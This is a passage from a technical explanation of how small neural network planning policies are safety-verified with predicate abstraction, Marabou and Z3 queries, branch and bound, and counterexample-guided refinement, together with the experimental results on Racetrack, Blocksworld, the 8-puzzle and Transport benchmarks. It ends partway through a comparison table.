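| Policy-restricted applicability | Does the guard of o hold in some state of A where the policy chooses the label of o? | operator o, for every target |

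A failed selection test saves the most work. In the 8-puzzle, each of the four labels covers 16 operators, two for each tile. If the policy never chooses "left" in a group, one test rules out all 16 operators and all their targets.

Policy-restricted applicability can fail even when the other two tests succeed. Suppose a different policy for the running example chose action a only at x = 3. In the group {2, 3}, the selection test for a would succeed because of x = 3, and the applicability test would succeed because x = 2 satisfies the guard x ≤ 2. But the policy would not choose a at x = 2, the only state in the group where the guard holds, so a would have no transitions from this group under that policy.

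The applicability test does not involve the network, so Z3 solves it directly. The other two tests contain the whole network, so each has a relaxed version for Marabou and an exact version. The algorithm runs the relaxed version first.

If one of these tests is satisfiable, it rules nothing out and the time spent on it is wasted. This happens often when there are few predicates, because the groups are then large and the policy is more likely to choose any given label somewhere in the group. Queries about large groups also take longer. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann found that the extra network tests usually slowed the computation down for coarse abstractions and could speed it up for fine ones, so they switched these tests off in their main experiments. In Racetrack, the selection test and policy-restricted applicability are the same test, because every label has a single operator without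 a guard.

#### Policies that choose only among applicable actions

Applicability tests have a second use when the policy filters out impossible actions. Each competing label k then adds the condition "nₗ > nₖ, or no operator with label k is applicable". A naive encoding expands this condition into mʳ combinations for r operators with m guard conditions each.

Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid the list by writing a separate condition for each operator o with label k:

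nₗ > nₖ, or at least one condition in the guard of o fails.

Together, these r conditions are equivalent to the original one. If nₗ > nₖ, they all hold. Otherwise, they all hold only if every operator's guard fails. With 16 operators and three conditions per guard, the original form has more than 43 million combinations of failed conditions, while the new form has 16 disjunctions with four alternatives each. Marabou may still have to search through combinations, but the query no longer needs to list them.

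The encoder can drop many of these disjunctions before the search starts. If the applicability test for o has already failed in the source group, o's guard is false in every state there, so its disjunction is always true. In the running example, the predicate x ≥ 3 puts the state 3 in a group of its own, where a is not applicable, so the policy has to choose b whatever the network's outputs are.

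The query also becomes simpler when a guard always holds. In the group {0, 1}, the guard x ≤ 2 always holds, so the condition for choosing b reduces to n_b > n_a. To detect such cases, Vinzent and Hoffmann compute the smallest and largest values a linear expression can take within the variables' bounds. For 2x − y ≥ 1, with x from 2 to 3 and y from 0 to 2, the smallest value is 2·2 − 2 = 2, so the condition always holds. If the largest value were below 1, the condition could never hold. The same check works for the comparison nₗ > nₖ, using Marabou's bounds on the network's outputs.

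### Computing all transitions from a group

The 2022 paper puts these tests together in an algorithm that takes one group A and finds all transitions leaving it:

1. Take each label l in turn. If a selection test fails, go on to the next label.
2. Take each operator o with label l in turn. If an applicability test fails, with or without the policy, go on to the next operator.
3. Find the predicates whose truth value is the same after every move by o from A, and fix those values in the target.
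4. Enumerate the possible truth values of the remaining predicates.
5. For each complete target, run the network-free, relaxed and exact tests, and add the transition if all are satisfiable.

Only the exact test in step 5 is required. Leaving out one of the other tests, or the shortcuts in steps 3 and 4, means more work but gives the same abstraction.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because an operator's description does not list the groups it leads to. A program that explores individual states applies the update to get the next state. But a group contains many states, whose successors can be in different groups, so in principle every combination of truth values is a possible target.

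Suppose x ranges from 0 to 99 and there are nine predicates, x ≥ 10, x ≥ 20 and so on up to x ≥ 90. They have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of truth values. Most of these are contradictory. For example, x ≥ 50 can't be true when x ≥ 30 is false. The algorithm computes such relations between pairs of predicates once, before the search begins. Whenever it sets one predicate, it also sets all the others whose values this determines. Here, this leaves only the ten combinations that describe actual groups.

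The source group and the operator further narrow the possible targets. If x is between 40 and 49, an operator that adds 1 to x gives a value between 41 and 50. Every predicate up to x ≥ 40 is then true, and every predicate from x ≥ 60 upwards is false. Z3 establishes this with a small test for each predicate. For example, it checks whether x′ ≥ 40 can be false after the move, and if it can't, the predicate must be true. Only x ≥ 50 remains open, so there are two possible targets instead of ten.

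The reduction in search multiplies when there are several variables. If a second variable y has nine predicates of its own and the operator does not change y, all nine keep their truth values, so only two of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations are still possible targets. Each predicate fixed in this way halves the part of the search below it.

Relations between pairs of predicates don't rule out every contradiction. If x and y are non-negative integers, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 together imply x + y ≥ 2, but neither implies it alone. The algorithm may therefore construct a target in which the first two are true and the third is false. No state satisfies this target, so the network-free test rejects it. Incomplete pruning leads to some extra Z3 calls but can't put a false transition into the abstraction.

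To build the abstraction, the algorithm first finds all groups that contain a start state, using a similar enumeration. It then expands only these groups and those the policy can reach from them in the abstraction, until no new groups appear. In the 2022 version, the search continues after it reaches an unsafe group, because other start groups may still be safe.

If the abstraction later needs more predicates, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann reuse much of this work through two rules. If no transition with a given label exists between two groups, none exists between any parts of those groups. If a transition exists and its witness moves from one new part to another, the transition between those parts also exists and needs no new test.

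In the running example, the exact test without predicates shows that *a* never leads from the single group back to itself. This result also rules out all four possible transitions by *a* after the predicate x ≥ 2 divides the group. The relaxed test alone would not have ruled them out, because it allows non-integer values and finds x = 1.5. An exact test that seems slow in a coarse abstraction can therefore save tests in every finer one. The rule about witnesses also requires an actual state, so it cannot use a non-integer witness from Marabou.

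### Using Marabou's bounds in Z3

If the relaxed test is satisfiable, Z3 can then run the exact test. Marabou has already computed bounds for the neurons, and Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use these bounds to remove the if-then-else expression from Z3's query for every neuron with only one possible activation case.

Using Marabou's bounds in Z3 removes no integer solutions, because the bounds hold for every real-valued solution of the relaxed test, and these include all the integer ones. However, the bounds must apply to the whole query. When Marabou splits on a neuron, it derives further bounds that hold only in one of the resulting cases, and using those in Z3 could remove a valid solution.

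Take the test for b from {2, 3} to itself. In this group 2x − 3 is between 1 and 3, so u₁ = 2x − 3 and u₂ = 0, and the condition for choosing b, n_b > n_a, becomes

2x − 3 > 1/2, with x equal to 2 or 3.

Every activation case is already decided, so Z3 only has to solve a small linear problem over the integers. One solution is x = 2.

In a larger network, the bounds usually settle the states of only some neurons. If they settle 100 of 128, the number of combinations falls from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁸, or about 268 million. This leaves Z3 with far fewer choices, though it will not check every remaining combination one by one.

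Bounds can help even if they don't determine any neuron's activation case. In the 2021 version, Vinzent and Hoffmann gave Marabou's neuron bounds to Z3 directly. When the query is whether the policy ever chooses a, Marabou's backward propagation bounds 2x − 3 between −1/2 and 1/2. No integer x satisfies this, so Z3 can return "unsatisfiable" without deciding any activation case.

The bounds take little extra time because Marabou already computes them during the relaxed test. However, Z3's exact arithmetic no longer guarantees an exact answer by itself, because Marabou uses floating-point numbers. If a rounding error put a bound on the wrong side of zero, Z3 would solve the wrong query.

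### Branch and bound around Marabou

The exact test doesn't have to use Z3. If Marabou's witness consists entirely of integers, it already solves the exact test. If not, one can divide the problem at a non-integer value and call Marabou again. Suppose the witness assigns the value α to a state variable v, and α is not an integer. Every integer solution then satisfies one of two constraints:

v ≤ ⌊α⌋ or v ≥ ⌈α⌉,

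where ⌊α⌋ is the nearest integer below α and ⌈α⌉ the nearest integer above it. The algorithm adds each constraint to a separate copy of the relaxed query and solves both in the same way. It stops with "satisfiable" as soon as Marabou returns an integer witness, and with "unsatisfiable" once every branch has failed. Only the variables of the state before the move need this treatment, because the updates turn integers into integers.

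Here is the procedure on the question of whether the policy in the running example ever chooses a:

| Call | Range of x | Marabou's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | satisfiable, x = 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | unsatisfiable, n_b is at least 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | unsatisfiable, n_b is at least 1 |

Both branches fail, so the policy never chooses a. Z3 gave the same answer earlier. Calls 2 and 3 are also easier than call 1 because the smaller ranges determine whether each of the two neurons is active.

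Now change n_a from 1/2 to 3/2. The policy chooses a if |2x − 3| is below 3/2, which is true for x between 0.75 and 2.25. This interval contains the states 1 and 2. One possible run is the following:

| Call | Range of x | Marabou's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | satisfiable, x = 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | satisfiable, x = 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 only | unsatisfiable, n_b is 3 |
| 4 | 2 only | satisfiable, x = 2 |

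The last witness, x = 2, is an integer. The outputs there are n_a = 3/2 and n_b = 1, so the policy chooses a. One witness is enough, so the procedure doesn't search the range from 0 to 1. Like this run, the 2021 pseudocode searches larger values first, but the order doesn't affect the answer.

The value 2.25 in call 2 is a tie, which Marabou allows because its constraints include their endpoints. An integer witness can also be a tie. If it is, branch and bound reports a transition that the strict query would exclude, so it is exact for the query with ≥ rather than >. This is harmless for safety proofs because it can only add transitions.

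#### Why it terminates

The argument relies on every state variable having a finite domain. Suppose that the variables' current bounds, which are integers, allow N different states.

- A non-integer α lies strictly between the bounds of its variable. Each of the two branches therefore contains at least one of the N states, and no state is in both.
- A branch that allows only one state can't divide again. All its bounds coincide, so any witness Marabou returns is that state.
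- There can thus be at most N branches at the end, which means at most N − 1 divisions and 2N − 1 calls to Marabou.

Each call also terminates, because Marabou is complete for ReLU networks over the reals. The final answer is correct because a division never removes an integer solution, and the procedure accepts only integer witnesses.

The running example has four states, so the limit is seven calls, and the original version needed three. A policy could reach the limit if it chose *a* near 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 but at no integer. Every range with more than one state would then contain a non-integer witness, and the procedure would have to separate all four states. For ten variables with ten values each, the limit is just under 20 billion calls, and each call may take exponential time in the number of neurons. In such a case, running the network on every state would be faster.

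The number of calls depends on how often the relaxed query has solutions where the exact one has none. Some of these cases have nothing to do with the network. Suppose x and y range from 0 to 99 and a guard requires 2x − 2y = 1. No integers satisfy this, because the left side is even, but x = 0.5 and y = 0 do. Branch and bound would need at least 198 divisions to rule the guard out. The 199 states (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on up to (99, 99) must all end up in different branches, because there is a non-integer solution between any two consecutive states. Z3 detects the parity conflict immediately, and since the network-free test runs first, branch and bound never starts.

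#### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes what "branch and bound" usually means in neural network research, which differs from the meaning here. The verifier computes a lower bound on a quantity that must stay positive. If the bound is too low to prove this, the verifier divides the problem and tries again. Dividing the input range is simple but inefficient when there are many inputs, so most verifiers instead split the problem by whether a ReLU neuron is active or inactive.

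In Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann's procedure, Marabou splits on neurons inside each call, and the outer loop splits on state variables. Both are needed, because splitting on neurons alone could never exclude x = 1.5, where the network does select a. A disjunction inside the Marabou query would have to list every value of every variable. The outer loop usually avoids this because it splits only where a non-integer witness turns up.

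One weakness of the outer loop is that it calls Marabou separately for each branch, and Marabou starts again each time. Z3 handles all its branches in a single search and can reuse learned clauses between them. Learned clauses could also carry over between Marabou calls, because each branch is a refinement of the query it came from.

### What each combination computes

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann compare five configurations in their 2022 paper. In all of them, Z3 runs the network-free tests.

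| Configuration | Relaxed test | Exact test | Transitions in the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | Z3 | exactly the right ones |
| Mar+Z3 | Marabou | Z3 | exactly the right ones |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | Marabou | Z3, with activation cases fixed by Marabou's bounds | exactly the right ones |
| BnB(Mar) | Marabou | branch and bound around Marabou | exactly the right ones |
| Mar | Marabou | none | all the right ones and perhaps some false ones |

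Apart from ties and rounding errors, the first four configurations produce the same abstraction and differ only in how long they take. Even that abstraction can contain spurious paths.

Mar's false transitions can make a proof fail even when the policy is safe, as a small extension of the running example shows. Suppose action a also sets a second variable z from 0 to 1, every start state has z = 0, and every state with z = 1 is unsafe. The only predicate is z ≥ 1. The policy never chooses a, so it is safe, and the four exact configurations prove it. Mar finds the witness x = 1.5 and adds a transition from the start group to the unsafe group, so its proof fails.

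If we add the predicate x ≥ 2, every relaxed test for a becomes unsatisfiable and Mar succeeds as well. So we can often choose between doing more work on each test and using more predicates. As a compromise, a tool could give each exact test a time limit and keep the transition if time runs out. This would make the abstraction less precise, but its safety proofs would still be valid.

BnB(Mar) removes Z3 only from queries that contain the network. Z3 still decides which groups contain start states or unsafe states, finds the relations between predicates, fixes truth values in the targets, and runs the applicability and network-free transition tests. In the 2023 version, which finds predicates automatically, Z3 also checks whether the system could follow a suspicious path, ignoring the policy.

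The same division of work applies to the probabilistic operators of Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann. For these operators, a transition leads from one group to a combination of groups, one for each outcome. If an operator can succeed or fail, the test checks whether there is a single state in which the policy chooses the operator's label, success leads to group B and failure leads to group C. The query must describe the state after each outcome, but it still includes only one policy decision. Marabou handles the queries that include the network. Z3 also solves MaxSMT problems, which involve finding an assignment that maximises the number or total weight of satisfied constraints.

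Marabou can be replaced with another solver. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues point out that the method works for any kind of policy as long as some solver answers its transition tests correctly. Their policies are tree ensembles, which score each action by adding up the outputs of many decision trees, so they replace Marabou with Veritas, a solver for such ensembles.

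Veritas accepts only bounds on individual variables, so Jain and colleagues encode a constraint such as y − x = 3 by adding a tree for each pair of integer values that violates it. For x = 1 and y = 3, for example, the extra tree lowers the score of the action in question so far that the policy can't choose it. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but the constraints in these tests usually involve only a few variables. Jain and colleagues also tried Z3 and Gurobi for the transition tests, and Veritas was faster on all but the smallest problems.

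One of the benchmarks is a robot whose state variables are real numbers. Such a system requires no relaxation, so neither branch and bound nor a separate exact test is necessary.

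## What the experiments measured

All of these configurations give valid safety proofs, so the choice between them depends on how long they take and how many proofs they complete. The main evidence comes from a 2021 study on Racetrack alone and a 2022 study on four domains.

### Racetrack in 2021

Vinzent and Hoffmann trained four Racetrack policies with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. Each network has two hidden layers, with 16, 24, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. The map is the 35 by 12 one described earlier, but the model is simplified in two ways. Acceleration always succeeds, whereas in the original model it can fail at random. The model also checks for a collision only in the cell where the car lands, so a fast car can jump over a wall.

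The experiments measured how long it took to build the abstraction and how many groups of states the search reached. They did not test whether the policies were safe. They used three configurations: Marabou alone, Marabou followed by Z3, and branch and bound around Marabou. Z3 ran the network-free tests in all three.

In the first experiment, the car has a single start state. Vinzent and Hoffmann acknowledge that one could simply run the policy to see what happens, since nothing in this version is random. They used this setting to measure how the amount of computation depends on the number of predicates. They started with one predicate for each of the four state variables, splitting its range in half, and kept adding predicates that split the pieces further. In the second experiment, they fixed the predicates and raised the number of start states in steps of 100, up to 1,000.

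Marabou alone was almost exact. With one start state, its count of reachable groups was indistinguishable from the exact count on the published plots. With many start states, a difference was visible only for the smallest network with 30 predicates. The relaxed tests never miss a transition, so Marabou alone finds every group that the exact method finds, and if the two counts are equal, the groups must be the same. A safety proof depends only on which groups are reachable, so in nearly all of these runs the exact tests with the network took extra time and would not have changed the verdict.

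Vinzent and Hoffmann found this somewhat surprising. Z3's network-free test may partly explain the result, since it removed some transitions that Marabou had accepted. They caution that results could differ in other domains.

Marabou alone was also the fastest configuration, and branch and bound was second. Running Marabou and then Z3 was the slowest, even though Z3 received the neuron bounds Marabou had computed. With 75 predicates, the Z3 version finished only with a single start state, while branch and bound completed every run in the second experiment. In the settings where the Z3 version finished, branch and bound took about as long as Marabou alone. The differences shrank as the predicates became finer, because the relaxed tests then produced fewer errors for the exact tests to correct.

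The number of reachable groups and the running time rose only slightly between 100 and 1,000 start states, presumably because most of the added states fell into groups that the search already had to explore. Handling more start states with little extra work is the main reason to group them, although 1,000 are still few enough to check one at a time.

### Four domains in 2022

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann adapted the three new domains from AI planning by adding unsafe states and moves that can fail. The exception is Transport, whose description mentions no failing moves. Racetrack stayed deterministic because a car can always crash if all its accelerations fail.

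| Domain | Instance | Start states | A state is unsafe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 35 by 12 map | 1,000, chosen at random | the car has hit a wall |
| Blocksworld | 6 blocks | 202 | every block is on the table |
| Blocksworld | 8 blocks | 4,139 | every block is on the table |
| SlidingTiles | 8-puzzle | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain position |
| Transport | 10 locations, 15 packages | over 11.7 million | the truck crosses the bridge with more than one package |

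Short conditions determine the number of start states. In Blocksworld, for example, a block may initially sit only on the table or on a block with a higher number. Any set of blocks can then form a stack in only one order, so each start state corresponds to one way of dividing the blocks into stacks. Six blocks can be divided in 203 ways, but the division with every block on the table is unsafe from the outset, which leaves 202 start states.

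The policies for each problem were neural networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Training rewarded reaching the goal and penalised unsafe states. In Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, some policies take the cost counters for failed moves as inputs and others do not. Policies with these inputs are more natural, but verifying them was sometimes infeasible, and in those cases the paper gives results for the policies without them.

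Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann added predicates step by step until the predicates separated every value of every variable, so that each group contained a single state. They chose the order by hand. In Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, they added the predicates on costs last because costs matter least for safety. In Transport, they added the predicates on the truck's location first. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

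### Which configuration was fastest

Z3 alone was hopeless, in the paper's assessment, and built the abstraction at only a few points across all the benchmarks. Running Marabou first helped a great deal, because many transitions then did not need to be checked with Z3, but the combination was still ineffective overall. Passing Marabou's bounds to Z3 brought another substantial improvement in some cases, including Racetrack.

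The largest gain came from removing Z3 from the network queries entirely. Branch and bound around Marabou was only slightly slower than Marabou alone, which skips the exact tests. This suggests that branch and bound seldom needed many calls to decide a transition, so its worst case of almost two calls per state, described earlier, was evidently not typical in these benchmarks.

### The runtime curve

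For a given policy, the running time depends heavily on the number of predicates. It is high with few predicates, falls as more are added, and then rises again. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann later called the low point the "sweetspot" and described this pattern as highly characteristic of the method.

With few predicates, each group is large, so a single query covers a wide region of network inputs. Many neurons can be active for some inputs in that region and inactive for others, which gives Marabou more cases to search. The 2021 study had already found that, with coarse predicates, total running time depended more on the time per network query than on the number of groups. The effect was strongest in Transport, where runs with small predicate sets were extremely slow.

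With many predicates, the individual queries are easier, but there are too many groups, and the running time eventually grows exponentially.

In Blocksworld, the low point came at 40% of the full predicate set for one problem and at 56% for the other. In both cases, this was the point at which the predicates separated all values of all variables except the move costs. Any further predicate divides groups by cost, which multiplies the number of groups without adding useful information about how many blocks are on the table.

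Racetrack has no such irrelevant variables. In the 2021 experiment with one start state, the running time and the number of reachable groups both fell again as the predicate set approached its full size. With one start state and no randomness, the fully refined abstraction is only the car's actual run, so there is very little left to explore.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann also ran ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and allows every possible move. It needs no network queries, so it was faster with few predicates, but with many predicates it was slower because it also had to follow the moves that the policy would never choose. Including a neural network can therefore make verification faster, though they note that this finding depends on the small size of their networks.

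The comparison covers only running time. Ordinary predicate abstraction could not have proved the Blocksworld policies safe, because without a policy a player can put every block on the table.

### Safety proofs

In Blocksworld, branch and bound proved the policy safe from every start state once all predicates except those on costs were included. The proof therefore succeeded at the lowest point on the runtime curve.

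In the 8-puzzle, the same level of detail was enough to prove 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states (98.8%) safe. Many of these proofs had already succeeded with fewer predicates. The remaining 61 states are unproved but not necessarily unsafe, because the path that blocks a proof may be spurious. A separate search did find a real unsafe path, two moves long, for the smallest cost-ignoring network.

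The Racetrack results were much weaker. No start state could be proved safe until the predicates distinguished every value of every variable. This is probably because a difference of one cell or one unit of velocity can decide whether the car hits a wall, so any group of several states mixes safe and unsafe ones. At that level of detail, the abstraction is identical to the real system, and building it amounts to checking the states individually, which can be done in simpler ways.

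### Enumeration and bounded model checking

The simplest competitor is explicit enumeration, which runs the policy from every start state, follows every possible outcome of each move and stores the states it has visited. It checked each Racetrack policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on every other problem. Failed moves largely explain this in Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, because each block or tile has its own cost counter and the possible combinations of costs multiply.

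The other competing method is bounded model checking, which checks whole paths of increasing length. The three values in each table cell are for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, and a dash means the search found no unsafe path.

| Problem | Longest length checked in 12 hours | Shortest unsafe path found | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12, 11, 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 36.9, 40.1, 316.5 |
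| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 6, 5, 4 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 5, 5, 4 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7, 3, 0 | 2, –, – | 72.8, –, – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3, 3, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| Transport | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, – | 57.0, 20,548, – |

The method was good at finding short unsafe paths but could not prove any of these policies safe. For the 8-block policies, it ruled out only unsafe paths of up to four or five moves.

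The table is less convincing as evidence that long paths are the problem. In Transport, the search took 5.7 hours to find an unsafe path of a single move for the 32-neuron network, although a single move requires only one copy of the network. For the 64-neuron network, it did not finish even that length. These results suggest that the solver was the problem, because the bounded model checker used Z3, and Z3 alone had also performed very badly on transition tests. The comparison therefore varies both the method and the solver, and a bounded model checker built on Marabou might have done better.

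Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann call their implementation straightforward and advise care in comparing the approaches. In 2023, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann used the bounded model checker in the established verification tool nuXmv on the same type of processor. It found the two-move violation in the 8-puzzle in 16.5 seconds, compared with 72.8 in 2022, and the one-move violation for the 32-neuron Transport network in 25 minutes, compared with 5.7 hours. For the 16-neuron Transport network it took longer, 246 seconds compared with 57. The 2022 figures therefore depend a good deal on the implementation.

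### The optional tests

The main experiments left out the selection and applicability tests that involve the network, which can rule out an action for all target groups at once. The technical report by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann compares five configurations, all using branch and bound, to show why. One has no optional network tests, three add relaxed tests for selection, applicability or both, and the last adds exact versions as well.

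No configuration was best throughout. The extra tests tended to help when the abstraction was fine and to slow the computation when it was coarse. The most useful was the relaxed test of whether the policy chooses an action in some state where that action is applicable. A tool could switch the tests on only once the abstraction is fine, but the study did not try this.

### How far the evidence reaches

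The networks have between 32 and 128 hidden neurons, and even the largest has fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. The number of possible activation patterns doubles with each added neuron, so these results are only weak evidence about networks with thousands of neurons.

No established benchmark set existed for this problem in 2022, so Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann adapted the domains, defined the unsafe states and trained the policies themselves. They published the tool and all the experiments, so others can check the results, but the chosen problems may still suit the method. For example, all the predicates that worked well split the range of a single variable at a constant, and a domain whose safety depends on relations between variables could be harder.

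The most serious limitation is that the predicates must be chosen by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann themselves call this the central weakness of the 2022 result, since the method was often infeasible away from the low point of the curve. Someone verifying a new policy would not know in advance where that point lies. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), an outside assessment, makes the same criticism, adding that supplying predicates by hand greatly increases the effort of testing and that most of the optimisations apply only to ReLU networks. Later methods, described in the next section, find the predicates automatically.

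The absolute running times are dated. Both studies used Intel Xeon E5-2650 processors, a server model from the 2010s, and cite the 2019 version of Marabou. The search procedure that Wu and colleagues describe for version 2.0 is considerably faster on many queries, but they used different benchmarks, so one cannot estimate current times by dividing the old ones by a fixed factor. A faster Marabou would lower the left side of the runtime curve, where network queries dominate, more than the right side, where the number of groups drives the running time.

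Random variation is another concern. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran automatic predicate selection with ten random seeds on some of the same benchmarks. For each configuration, the standard deviation of the running time was of the same order of magnitude as the average on at least eight of the 16 problems that any configuration solved. Verifying one policy for six blocks took 950 seconds on average, with a standard deviation in the thousands. Choosing predicates at random often worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so the researchers doubted that the benchmarks were large enough to tell the strategies apart.

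Much of this variation comes from how predicates are selected, because a different witness leads to different predicates and so to a different abstraction. With fixed predicates, as in the 2022 study, the exact abstraction is the same whichever witnesses the solvers return. Small differences in running time between configurations may still be due to chance, but the gap between Z3 alone and branch and bound is far too large for that.

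No one seems to have independently replicated either study. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists Marabou as a tool for checking single decisions, and its comparison table does not include policy predicate abstraction.

The closest thing to a repeat is *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, including Hoffmann, at the same university. They ran the 2023 version of the code, with automatic predicates, on 26 benchmark problems, most of them very large, with up to 10⁴⁵ states. The machines had newer AMD processors, and each run had 24 hours and 16 GB. Verification finished for only five of the 26 neural policies, proving four safe and one unsafe. For 18 of the 21 policies that timed out, the researchers found unsafe runs by simulating the policy, so those 18 could not have been proved safe.

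## From single tests to a verdict on the whole policy

The 2022 study used hand-picked predicates, but the code that Putrich and colleagues ran finds its own. It starts with none and searches the abstraction for a path from a start state to an unsafe state. If the path is spurious, the code adds predicates that help to remove it and searches again. If time allows, it ends with a verdict that the policy is safe or unsafe. This technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is standard in software verification, and Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann adapted it to neural policies in 2023.

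### Two sources of spurious paths

Even when every test is exact, the witness for one move may end in a different state from the one where the next move's witness starts, so a path in the abstraction may not exist in the real system.

Sometimes the system itself cannot take the next step of the abstract path, because in the state it actually reaches, the next operator's guard fails or its update leads to a different group. This can happen in any use of predicate abstraction, with or without a policy.

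In other cases the system could make the move, but the policy selects a different action in that state. The abstraction includes the transition only because the policy selects the required action in another state of the same group. Because the error comes only from the network's decisions, the fix is to separate the states where it selects that action from those where it doesn't.

A version of the running example has both problems. Let n_a be 3/2, so that the policy chooses a at x = 1 and x = 2 and waits at x = 0 and x = 3. As before, a also sets a second variable z from 0 to 1, and every state with z = 1 is unsafe. The only start state is x = 0, z = 0. The policy waits there forever, so it is safe. One possible run of the refinement loop proves this in four rounds:

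| Round | Path in the abstraction | Why the path is spurious | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | length zero, since all states share one group | no start state has z = 1 | z ≥ 1 |
| 2 | one move by a, with witness x = 2 | the policy waits at x = 0 | x ≥ 2 |
| 3 | one move by a, with witness x = 1 | the policy waits at x = 0 | x ≥ 1 |
| 4 | none | – | – |

The system cannot follow the path from round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, the system could move from x = 0 to an unsafe state, but not under the policy. If the solver had returned x = 1 as the witness in round 2, the loop would have finished a round earlier.

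### Checking a path and refining the abstraction

When the search finds an abstract path to an unsafe group, the loop takes its sequence of operators and proceeds as follows:

1. Z3 looks for a start state from which the system can apply these operators in order and end in an unsafe state. The query ignores the policy.
2. If no such state exists, the loop adds predicates about the condition that failed and starts a new round.
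3. If Z3 finds a concrete path, the loop runs the network on each of its states. If the policy chooses the required action every time, the path is a real execution and the verdict is "unsafe".
4. Otherwise, the loop takes the first state s in which the policy chooses something else, adds predicates that separate s from the witness of the abstract transition, and starts a new round.

Adding only the failed condition in step 2 is often not enough, because the abstraction must also distinguish earlier states that lead to the condition from those that don't. The loop therefore traces the condition back through the updates. Suppose x = 3 is unsafe and the path has two moves that each add 1 to x. The condition x ≥ 3 at the end then means x ≥ 2 one move earlier and x ≥ 1 two moves earlier. These are the weakest preconditions of x ≥ 3, and the loop adds all of them. It does the same with the predicates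 from step 4.

Step 4 uses witness splitting. For each variable whose value differs between s and the witness, it adds one predicate that puts the boundary right next to the witness. If x is 0 in s and 2 in the witness, the predicate is x < 2. The true boundary between the policy's decisions may be elsewhere, and approaching it may take several rounds, as in the example. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann leave a more precise description of that boundary to future work.

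They also tried concretization exclusion, a cruder method that separates s from every other state using up to two predicates per variable. It was faster than witness splitting on 11 problems, most of them easy, but solved three fewer problems overall.

Step 3 takes only a few evaluations of the network and no solver. Checking whether the policy follows these operators from any start state in the group would be more thorough, but it would need one copy of the network per move, which the abstraction was meant to avoid. Step 3 can therefore miss a real violation for a while. If x = 1 were also a start state in the example, the policy would be unsafe, since it chooses a there. Z3 might still return the path from x = 0, which the policy doesn't take, and the loop would treat that path as spurious. Once the predicates separate 0 from 1, the loop can no longer miss the path from 1.

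### Why the loop always ends

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann prove that the loop reaches a correct verdict after finitely many rounds. The key claim is that every refinement separates at least two states that were previously in the same group.

To see why, consider the witnesses of the transitions along the spurious path. Before the refinement, each witness leads to a state in the same group as the next witness. If the new predicates separate any such pair, the claim holds. If they separate none, the witnesses still form a connected chain of groups. The traced-back predicates must then distinguish the start of this chain from the start of the concrete path that Z3 found, because the relevant condition has different truth values at their far ends. The refinement therefore separates two start states that were in the same group.

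N states can form at most N non-empty groups, so the loop can refine at most N − 1 times. After N − 1 refinements, every state would have its own group and no path could be spurious. For a system with billions of states, this bound is too large to be useful, and whether a run finishes in reasonable time has to be tested by experiment.

### Verdicts on 27 policies

The 2023 experiments used the benchmarks of the previous year without Racetrack, which explicit enumeration handles easily. The time limit was again 12 hours. With witness splitting, the loop decided 20 of the 27 policies:

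| Domain | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 7 |

All seven undecided policies have 32 or 64 neurons per layer. The loop tended to run out of time at around 80 predicates. The two safety proofs for the 8-puzzle are exceptions with 123 and 128 predicates, but each took more than 11 hours.

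Much of this success depends on how the search looks for unsafe groups. Each round can stop at the first path found, so finding one quickly shortens the round. The search orders groups by how many predicates differ in truth value from what the unsafety condition requires, and expands those with the fewest first. With this ordering, it solved seven more problems, and the time to find a violation for one 8-block policy fell from about eight hours to under three minutes. Reusing transitions from earlier rounds also helped, but usually only a little.

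Most refinements concerned the system rather than the policy. Of the two runs that proved an 8-puzzle policy safe, the one with more rounds had 72 refinements, only 14 of them due to the network's decisions. This is unsurprising, since the loop starts without any predicates and first has to build up a description of how the puzzle works. In Transport the proportion was reversed, and in one case 20 of 22 rounds were due to the policy. The researchers presume that the loop kept trying start states until it found one from which the policy is actually unsafe.

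For comparison, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann encoded the same policies for the model checker nuXmv and ran six of its algorithms. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved a single policy safe. On the unsafe policies the results were mixed:

| Unsafe policy | Moves to violation | Refinement loop | Fastest nuXmv algorithm |
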